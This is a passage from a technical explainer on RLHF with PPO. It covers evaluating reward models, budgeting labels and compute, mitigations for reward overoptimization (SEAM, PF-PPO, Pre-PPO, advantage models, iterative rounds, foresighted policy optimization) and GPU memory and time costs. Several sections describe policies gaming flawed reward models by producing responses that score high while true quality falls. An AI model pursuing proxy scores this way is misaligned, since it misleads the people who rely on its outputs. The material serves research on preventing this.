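2. Have people compare one pair of responses per prompt, and check how often the reward model agrees. At 70% accuracy, 500 pairs give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. At the Skywork team's prices, this costs $50 to $350.
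3. Divide all 5,000 scores by their overall standard deviation and calculate the variance for each prompt. A low average, or many prompts with a variance near zero, suggests that learning will be slow.
4. Check what the variance consists of. A reward model that strongly favours long answers can have high variance and still teach the wrong thing, and adding random noise to the scores would raise variance too.
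5. Run PPO briefly with the two or three best candidates, and have people or an independent model compare the resulting policies.

No minimum reward variance has been established, so the figures are most useful for comparing reward models on the same policy. The short PPO runs are worth doing because best-of-N sampling can't replace them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its score gaps, since the method only picks the highest-scoring response. That helps explain why reward models that improve best-of-N results often do much less for PPO.

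### Dividing a fixed budget

If the reward model often disagrees with people about the policy's own responses, the first step should be to get better comparison pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, replacing all the off-policy pairs with on-policy ones raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. Keeping a quarter of the pairs off-policy barely reduced either measure, and accuracy on other models' responses was 10 percentage points higher than with on-policy pairs alone. Hou and colleagues' maths experiment suggests that new labels should also cover many different prompts.

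A larger reward model makes most sense when the comparison pairs are already good and the policy needs to improve at maths or other reasoning. For chat, the evidence is mixed, so a team should first compare two sizes in short runs. Teams should also expect less from RLHF when the policy is large, whatever the size of the reward model.

Hou and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt helped most between one and four samples, and they recommend four or eight. Beyond that, a larger reward model is probably a better use of computation. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. With four models of 9 billion parameters, PPO therefore needs about 180 billion operations per token. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raises this by about a quarter, or to 2.3 times the original if the critic is enlarged to match. Going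 from 4 to 16 samples per prompt multiplies the computation by four, and in Hou and colleagues' results it gained 0.7 points, while the larger reward model gained 1.2. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to train the larger reward model and the extra memory it needs, which may rule it out on a small cluster.

Adding more PPO prompts was the least useful option. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and found that the reward rose throughout training, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then very little.

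## What happens when the policy moves beyond what the reward model has learned to judge?

A reward model that judges the starting policy's responses well can still fail later in the same run. PPO raises the probability of any response that scores better than the critic predicted, even if the reward model has overrated it. Each update also makes the policy's responses less like the preference pairs the reward model was trained on. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives.

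Random errors in the scores would only make the gains smaller than they look. Suppose a response's score equals its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that selecting high scores then gives a fixed share of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

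If the reward model's error has half the variance of response quality, a response that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality 2 points above average, so higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

Quality falls when a pattern that held in the preference pairs stops holding. Suppose labellers always preferred the more detailed summary of the beach post, and no labelled summary had more than four details. The reward model may learn that more details are always better. PPO can then produce a summary with ten details crammed into 48 tokens, which scores higher than any labelled summary but is hard to read. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, this happens mainly at high scores because the reward model was trained on the initial model's outputs, most of which deserve low scores. Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

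### How far the policy can go

Measuring overoptimization with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place. Its "gold" score counted as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each model's scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following

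$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model's results. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The peak is where the derivative is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

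With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $\log d^{*}$ is 1.5, so $d^{*}$ is 4.5 and the gain peaks at 0.90, at a KL divergence of 20. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.15 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 106 and raises the gain there to 1.55.

| KL divergence | Gain with $\beta = 0.2$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 1.53 |
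| 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

The formula also shows how much gain the policy loses by missing the peak. At $s$ times the best distance, the policy achieves a fraction $s(1-\log s)$ of the highest gain, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It achieves 85% at half the best distance and 61% at twice that distance. Stopping early is therefore safer when a team is unsure where the peak lies. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so half the distance takes about half the steps. The formula does not hold very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

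Larger reward models allowed the policy to go further. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the constants followed a less clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same pairs hardly helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

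The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, although its score improved less. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

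In one example from the paper, a small reward model picked the best of several answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from ten answers, and the gold model scored that 0.48. When it had 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado. The small model scored this answer 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model scored it −0.34. When it had 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, so the experiment measures only part of the problem. In a real run, the labels can also differ from what people want.

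### What later work changed

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

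Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the missing rule for the amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$ and the team has $M$ comparisons, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

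where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. A larger $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. While $K$ is the smaller term, moving further from the starting policy can bring larger gains. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the labels set the limit. With $p = 1$, that happens at a KL divergence of 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 for 100,000. The maximum gain rises from 4.45σ to 4.94σ, so ten times as many labels add only 11%.

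The test of the rule used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The reward models were then used to choose among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, and a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore shows that gains grow slowly with data, but it hardly distinguishes between the two formulas. The number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, and this greater variety may have caused some of the improvement.

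Aouad and colleagues did not test PPO. Gao and colleagues report that PPO needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gain, so a PPO run shouldn't use 10 or 12 as its KL limit. More labels let a team train for longer, but the extra training doesn't grow in proportion to the labels' cost.

### Mismatch on the policy's own responses

Reward models can have trouble with a policy's responses even before PPO changes the policy. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made ten policies and ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using different amounts of training data, up to 10,000 Stack Exchange answers for the policies and 100,000 preference pairs for the reward models. They combined the policies and reward models in PPO runs and had GPT-4 grade the results. Better policies and better reward models improved the results until they reached what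 the paper calls saturation, after which further improvements to either made no difference.

To find the cause, they took 1,000 of the PPO prompts and collected answers from the best policy and the fifth-best. Annotators with computer science expertise chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it. The best reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of the pairs, though the paper's abstract gives 35%. Using larger versions of Llama 2 did not help. Agreement was 60.5% with 7 billion parameters, 60.7% with 13 billion and 60.4% with 70 billion.

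Some of this disagreement may have been unavoidable. People often disagree about two responses from the same policy, and two answers from similar policies may be just as hard to compare. But Lu and colleagues got better results from PPO when they removed the prompts that caused disagreement, so at least part of the mismatch was harmful.

They then developed SEAM, a score that finds such prompts without human judgements. For each prompt $x$, it needs a known good answer $y^{*}$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$:

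$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\frac{\log \pi(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \max\{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^{*}),\ 0\}$$

The error $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which the reward model scores a worse answer above the good one. It is multiplied by the policy's average log-probability per token for the worse answer. If the good answer scores 2.0 and a worse one scores 2.5 with a log-probability of −1.8, the worse answer adds 0.5 × (−1.8) = −0.9 to the prompt's total. A worse answer that scores 1.5 adds nothing. The prompts to remove are those with the lowest totals.

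The researchers intended to give more weight to errors that the policy is likely to produce, but the formula as printed does the reverse. An unlikely answer with a log-probability of −9.3 and the same $\varepsilon_i$ contributes −4.65, five times as much as the likely answer. This may be one reason the version of SEAM that used adversarial text, which had average log-probabilities between −9 and −10, worked worst. The version that used answers GPT-4 had deliberately written to be worse gave the best results.

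Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores improved PPO's results by 4.5%, while removing 20% at random made no significant difference. In another test, performance peaked when the researchers removed about 40% and declined beyond that. They also kept the lowest-scoring fifth and created extra training examples from it for both models. This worked 4% better than standard augmentation and about as well as creating extra examples from every prompt.

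SEAM only ranks prompts, so a team can't use it to determine how many are harmful. The ranking also depends on the models. The best and fifth-ranked pairs of policy and reward models shared 64% of the prompts in their lowest-scoring fifths, so a team should recalculate the scores when either model changes. Removing a prompt doesn't correct the reward model, and users may still ask similar questions.

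### Choosing which responses to train on

Another approach keeps the prompts but trains on only some of the responses. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that a code reward model's high and low scores were more reliable than its middling ones. Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and ranks them by score. One version trains on the highest-scoring response half the time and on a random other response otherwise. Another chooses between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

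The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a policy with about 7 billion parameters solved on its first attempt. HumanEval and MBPP are standard tests, and the researchers built the third from LeetCode contests.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| Standard PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO on all sampled responses | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
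| Best response only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best or random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best or worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Much of the improvement over standard PPO came from sampling several responses per prompt. The policy trained with the best-or-random filter solved only four or five more problems on HumanEval (out of 164) and on LeetCode (out of 160) than the policy trained on all the responses. Training on the best response alone worked badly, probably because the policy also needs poor responses for comparison.

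The explanation based on unreliable scores may also be incomplete. In a test on elementary-school maths, the best-or-random filter raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% with a reward model. It also raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% when a program checked each final answer against the correct one, even though such a check makes few errors. The filter may help partly by giving the policy a clearer contrast between responses. On a broader set of tasks with a different model, results ranged from 0.2 points worse on code to 2.3 points better on logic, so the earlier benefit for code was not repeated.

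Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a filter before running PPO by sampling responses from the supervised policy, applying the filter, grouping the remaining responses by score, and checking how well each group's average score predicts its true quality. This requires a measure of true quality, which is easy to get for code but hard to get for chat. Such a filter can't help when the reward model gives its highest scores to bad responses.

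### Choosing prompts by their scores

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million prompts to an original set of one million. PPO gave no better results, and performance started to fall after about 3,500 steps. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave 0.5 when the two were equally good. For about 90% of the new prompts, the response scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the responses, they found many that were worse than the reference but contained patterns that raised the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

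Their method, Pre-PPO, keeps the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts within each type of task and adds them to the original set. The researchers selected the prompts with a 25-billion-parameter model and reused the selection for a 150-billion-parameter model. On their harder test set, Pre-PPO raised the larger model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.1. Also starting the run with maths and coding prompts raised it to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the larger model scored 67.6 with both changes and 64.4 with ordinary PPO.

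Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. Low scores are an imperfect guide to which prompts are useful, though. The filter discarded useful maths and logic prompts, and adding them back helped slightly. If the policy can't do a task at all, all its responses may score badly, and it learns little from the prompt.

Pre-PPO compares prompts within a type of task and avoids those with high scores, while PF-PPO ranks responses to the same prompt and trains on the highest-scoring ones. Because they make different comparisons, the two methods don't contradict each other. A high average score for a prompt can mean that the reward model overrates everything the policy writes for it, and ranking the responses won't reveal this. The reward models and tasks also differed, so neither result shows that high scores are reliable or unreliable in general. A team can check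 whether high scores are reliable in its own setup by reading a sample of its highest-scoring responses.

Replacing the reward model with a checker, where possible, is more effective. On tasks that Shen and colleagues scored with a checker, such as unit tests for code, performance kept improving throughout training. It improved until about step 2,800 with a reward model that saw the correct answer, and until about step 2,100 with one that saw only the best of several supervised responses. Creative writing and most chat have no correct answer to check, so prompt selection can postpone the decline there but not remove its cause.

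### Putting scores on a common scale

A reward model may also score one type of task higher than another for no good reason. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) found that their reward model's scores had clearly different distributions for coding and for question answering. They suggest that a policy can then carry coding habits into its answers to ordinary questions, because coding responses score higher.

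Their solution, the advantage model, scores each response relative to what the policy would be expected to get on the same prompt:

$$a(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y')]$$

A separate network output estimates the expected reward, since averaging over every possible response is impossible. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma(a_w - a_l) - \log\sigma(m - a_w) - \log\sigma(m + a_l)$$

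The first term is the usual comparison. The other two discourage scores above $m$ for preferred responses and below $-m$ for rejected ones, with $m = 2.5$. The second term pushes a preferred response's advantage down with a gradient of 0.92 when the advantage is 5, and 0.08 when it is 0.

PPO already subtracts the critic's predicted reward, and adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy for that prompt. With a perfect critic, the advantage model's subtraction would therefore make no difference. In practice, the critic has to learn each prompt's typical score during the run, and the advantage model gives it less to learn.

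The same paper proposes selective rehearsal to keep the policy from losing existing abilities. The method groups the PPO prompts by topic and picks the highest-scoring responses from the initial policy in each group. During PPO, the policy also trains on those responses with a next-token prediction loss, weighted at 0.01. Peng and colleagues tested both methods on a 176-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting responses with the supervised policy's, both on new prompts and on examples that the supervised policy already handled well.

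| Training | New prompts: wins / losses | Familiar examples: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| PPO with the advantage model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |
| The same, plus selective rehearsal | 15.8% / 9.8% | 10.3% / 8.0% |

The advantage model largely prevented the loss of earlier abilities. It ranked responses only slightly more accurately than the ordinary reward model, at 69.4% against 69.3% on Anthropic's data, so the benefit probably came from its more even scores. Selective rehearsal added little, and with 2,623 new prompts and 1,704 familiar examples, the difference could be due to chance. The runs lasted only 100 steps, too few to show whether either method works when the policy moves much further. Neither method can correct a reward model that ranks two responses in the wrong order. Rehearsal may even reinforce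 the reward model's mistakes, because the same model's scores determine which responses are rehearsed.

### Collecting new pairs

These methods all change how PPO uses the scores or the prompts, but none of them adds human judgements of the updated policy's responses. To get those, a team has to collect new comparisons of pairs from the updated policy, then retrain the reward model on them and run PPO again.

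Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the gain becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.2$, moving to a KL divergence of 80 in one run gave a gain of 0.55. Splitting the same distance equally into four rounds, with a new reward model for each, gives a gain of 0.76 per round, or about 3.0 in total. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model works as well for its policy as the first did. The researchers tested neither assumption. The formula also implies that the total gain would keep growing without limit as rounds are added, which cannot be true.

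*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the rounds at Anthropic and Meta as roughly weekly, with crowdworkers comparing responses from the newest models. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model. According to *Llama 2*, Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, training the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses. After that, the team ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. The team kept 1.5 million open-source pairs in the reward model's training data throughout.

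Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with new comparison pairs to those trained on a fixed dataset. The new pairs also included many more high-quality responses, which should help the reward model tell good responses from very good ones. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that crowdworkers' ratings during training did not match the reward models' predictions, so the scores were not fully reliable even with the new pairs.

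Teams differ on what to do with old pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta, which used DPO for the image-understanding part of Llama 3, kept only recent batches and dropped those from sufficiently different models. Old pairs are less relevant to the current policy but cover a wider range of responses. The experiments with on-policy and off-policy pairs described earlier suggest keeping some old pairs along with the new ones.

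If labels are cheap, time limits a round of data collection more than money does. At the Skywork team's prices and pace, 10,000 new pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take about three to five weeks. Retraining the reward model is a small part of the computation. If all models are the same size and all responses the same length, a PPO run with 100,000 responses needs about 17 times as much computation as training the reward model for one pass over 10,000 pairs. This is why teams collect a large batch before each update instead of updating after every label.

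A team can spend less by adjusting the reward model with the labels it already has. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to pairs that resemble the current policy's output. This requires no new samples or labels, but reweighting can't help with responses unlike any in the old data.

If labellers share a bias, each new round of labels repeats it. Responses also tend to become more alike as PPO continues, which Shen and colleagues observed throughout their runs. Similar responses are harder to compare, so later rounds may provide less information for the same price.

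### When repeated rounds make things worse

Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses creates a feedback loop, because the policy determines what the next reward model learns. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analysed this loop mathematically and found that the gradient for the long-term objective has two parts. The ordinary gradient, the only part PPO uses, treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term accounts for how the policy's responses will change the reward model.

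In a simplified case where the reward model learns a response's true quality $U$ directly, the steering term is approximately

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $\nabla_\phi r$ measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. An overrated response gets a deduction and an underrated one gets a bonus. Without this correction, the policy moves towards overrated responses, and the next reward model trains mostly on them. One might expect correct labels to fix the problem. But if the reward model is too small to represent people's preferences accurately, correcting one error can create another elsewhere, and the policy can move on to that one. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

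The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the missing term to the score. True quality is unknown in practice, so one version estimates the error from how the score changed when the reward model was last updated. Suppose two responses both score 2.0 now, but one scored 2.6 before the update and the other 1.9. The simplest form of the method, with a weight of 0.5, adds half of each change to the current score, giving 1.7 and 2.05. The policy then favours the second response, whose score rose.

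In a small simulation with a known best answer, ordinary training first approached that answer and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. That version of FPO used the true quality of answers, which no real team knows. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small, and ordinary training worked much better with a larger one.

The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using best-of-8 sampling instead of PPO and another language model instead of human labellers. A separate model then compared answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, FPO won 63% of the comparisons when it used the labelling model to estimate errors, and 55% when it used only changes in the score. These results show that the correction helped, but they don't show whether ordinary training had collapsed, because the comparison did not include the starting policy. The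 researchers updated only the reward model's final layer, which limited how much it could learn from new labels. A team that retrains its whole reward model may have less trouble with collapse.

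## How much memory and time do the four models need, and how can this be reduced?

Larger reward models, extra rollouts and repeated rounds of training need more computing power, and even a basic PPO run needs four models. A small team may have one machine with eight 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs), or 640 GB of memory in total. Whether the models fit depends mainly on how many parameters the team trains, because a trained parameter takes eight times as much memory as a frozen one.

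### A memory budget

A frozen model needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes each at 16-bit precision. A model being trained also needs a 16-bit gradient for each weight. Adam, the usual optimizer, adds a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. The total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. The table shows the resulting memory in GB for models with 7 billion (7B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters.

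| Setup | Policy | Critic | Reference | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 7B models, policy and critic fully trained | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| The same with a 70B reward model | 112 | 112 | 14 | 140 | 378 |
| The same with a 70B reward model and critic | 112 | 1,120 | 14 | 140 | 1,386 |
| Four 7B models, training only small adapters | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 56 + adapters |
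| Adapters on one shared 7B base | 14 for all four | – | – | – | 14 + adapters |

A 70B reward model adds only 126 GB by itself. The total rises much more if the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, as in both OpenAI papers, because the team must then train a 70B critic. This setup would not fit on two eight-GPU machines. Removing a 7B critic saves 112 GB, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as close to half the memory.

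Some teams keep gradients at 32 bits, which raises memory use to 18 bytes per trained parameter. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses that figure to calculate that four 7B models need 280 GB.

These totals apply when every model is sharded, meaning divided between the GPUs. Splitting 252 GB evenly over eight GPUs puts 31.5 GB on each. Partial sharding takes far more memory per GPU. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) sharded only Adam's data, so every GPU held its own copy of the weights and gradients. They estimated that full PPO with Llama 7B would take 220 GB per GPU with this setup.

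Training and generation need extra space on top of this. Computing gradients requires the intermediate results, or activations, of every layer. A trained model has to keep them all, while a frozen model can reuse the same space from layer to layer, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. During generation, the policy also stores two lists of numbers per layer for each token, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to add the next one. For a Llama 7B model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, this cache takes

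$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.52 \text{ MB per token}$$

A prompt and response totaling 2,048 tokens therefore take 1.07 GB. If the four models leave 48.5 GB free on a GPU, the GPU can generate at most 45 such responses at once. Newer models often need less memory. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, stores a quarter as much per token.

A team that fills more than half its GPU memory with models may run out during training. Li and colleagues trained a 4B policy and critic on eight GPUs, without a reward or reference model. The formula gives 16 GB per GPU for this setup, but their software reserved 32.4 GB at its peak.

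### Where the time goes

Each PPO step has three stages: generation, scoring and updating. Hu, Wu and colleagues (*OpenRLHF*, 2024) timed these stages for 1,024 prompts with Llama 2 models on A800 GPUs. Li and colleagues timed them for 1,024 longer responses, with a checker instead of the reward model.

| Stage | 7B, 16 GPUs (Hu) | 70B, 32 GPUs (Hu) | 4B, 8 GPUs (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 263 s (56%) | 2,253 s (50%) | 181 s (31%) |
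| Scoring | 33 s (7%) | 323 s (7%) | 81 s (14%) |
| Updating | 171 s (36%) | 1,801 s (40%) | 311 s (53%) |
| Copying weights and other work | 4 s (1%) | 112 s (2%) | 6 s (1%) |
| Whole step | 471 s | 4,489 s | 582 s |

Generating responses takes longer than processing finished ones, although both require about the same number of operations. In Li and colleagues' runs, the policy took 181 seconds to generate the responses and 43 seconds to process them. The policy can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it has to generate them one by one, and the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each new token.

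A GPU takes the same time to read the weights however many responses it is generating, so large batches are much more efficient. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with Llama 3.1 8B on A40 GPUs. With each copy of the model spread over two GPUs, adding one token to each response took 15.4 milliseconds for a single response and 24.4 milliseconds for 128 responses.

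This efficiency disappears towards the end of a batch, when most responses have finished and a few long ones are still running. PPO normally updates only after the whole batch has finished. In Zhao and colleagues' maths data, 2.2% of responses ran past 16,000 tokens, so if lengths are independent, 94% of batches of 128 contain at least one response that long. Generation took 64–82% of each step, and for 46–82% of that time only one response was unfinished. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, each GPU's average computing rate fell from 13.7 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion by the end.

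Other recent measurements also show large waste on reasoning and agent tasks. *TIDE* (2026) reports that 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step are wasted, counting both idle GPUs and GPUs with too few responses to work efficiently. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that idle gaps can take up more than 60% of generation time. A policy that writes summaries of at most 48 tokens would lose very little GPU time this way.

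Lowering the length limit on responses is the simplest remedy, but it can reduce quality. When Li and colleagues cut the limit for ordinary PPO from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, 300 steps took 327 GPU-hours instead of 388, and average accuracy on two maths tests fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. Zhao and colleagues instead spread the model over more GPUs once only a few responses were unfinished. Using eight GPUs instead of two cut the time per token for a single response from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds, but made a full batch slower. Switching at the right moment shortened whole steps by up to 27% without changing the data PPO learns from.

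### Training only small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the layer's output becomes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \Big(W + \frac{\alpha}{k}BA\Big)h_{\text{in}}$$

where $B$ has $k$ columns, $A$ has $k$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With $k = 8$, $A$ and $B$ have only 65,536 between them, and only these need gradients and Adam's data.

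Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA adapters to run PPO on LLaMA 7B with two A100 GPUs instead of eight. They trained 16.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size. The resulting policy won 47.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while a published policy with full training won 46.7%. This doesn't show that adapters are better, because the published policy had trained for fewer steps and Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to repeat the full training. With the LoRA setting $\alpha$ at 1, the default in their software, the win rate was about 6 percentage points lower than with $\alpha = 64$.

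*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) gives a more controlled comparison of adapters and full training, on six datasets. The experiments used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, but kept a critic. In reinforcement learning, adapters cut peak memory to 74–80% of what full training needed and made the runs 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. In reward model training, they cut memory to 43–74%. The memory savings in reinforcement learning are much smaller than the budget above suggests, probably because much of the peak came from things that adapters don't shrink, such as the frozen models and the generation cache.

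With the largest of Sidahmed and colleagues' three text-only models, adapters and full training gave about the same quality. Adapters did better on harmlessness (98.2% against 96.6%) and slightly worse on helpfulness (61.3% against 63.0%). The smallest model's win rate on Reddit summaries was 31.7% with adapters and 48.4% with full training, although Sidahmed and colleagues describe this model as falling only marginally short. A team with a small policy should compare adapters with full training before relying on them, especially as full training takes the least memory and time at that size.

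### Sharing one base among several models

Adapters also allow fewer copies of the frozen weights. The reference model is the policy as it was before PPO, so switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model. Similarly, if the critic started as a copy of the reward model, switching off the critic's adapter recovers the reward model. The four models then need only two sets of frozen weights. Santacroce and colleagues found that this saved about 20% of memory and performed as well as ordinary adapters.

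Their fuller version, Hydra-PPO, needs only one base model. They first train this model with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the reward score. The loss is the next-token loss on the preferred response plus 0.1 times the reward-model loss on the pair of responses. During PPO, the policy and critic each have their own adapter on this base, and with both adapters off, it acts as the reference and reward models.

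The table compares three versions on 80 GB GPUs. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each version with all the other methods in the study, including supervised training. The supervised policy's average win rate was 48.6% at 7B and 49.1% at 1.3B.

| | Adapters on four models | One base, two adapters | One base, one joint adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for models, per GPU | 53 GB | 16 GB | 14 GB |
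| Total memory, per GPU | 68 GB | 71 GB | 68 GB |
| Responses processed at once, per GPU | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Time per response | 18.8 s | 6.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Average win rate, 7B policy | 50.7% | 55.5% | 46.5% |
| Average win rate, 1.3B policy | 56.6% | 52.3% | 47.5% |

Sharing the base freed enough memory to process four responses at a time, which cut the time per response by 65%. The joint adapter saved a little more memory, but its policy did worse than the supervised one at both model sizes. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the policy and critic makes PPO less stable.

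Win rates alone aren't enough to tell whether sharing helped the 7B policy, because the Hydra version also started from a different supervised model with a more accurate reward output. The smaller model may not have had enough capacity for both tasks. The method also restricts the data a team can use, because the first training stage needs preference pairs and ordinary demonstrations have no rejected response.

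If all four models share one base, the reward model also has to be the same size as the policy. A team that wants a larger reward model could use two bases, a 7B one for the policy and reference model and a 70B one for the critic and reward model. The weights would take 154 GB plus the adapters, compared with 1,386 GB for full training. Santacroce and colleagues tested only models of equal size, so it is uncertain how well this combination would perform.

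### Offloading and quantisation

Offloading keeps data in the computer's main memory while the GPUs aren't using it. Adam's data is the best to offload, because it takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per trained parameter and the GPUs use it only for updates. Offloading it for a 7B policy and critic moves 168 GB and leaves 84 GB on the GPUs. The frozen models can also stay in main memory between scoring stages, which saves another 28 GB for most of each step.

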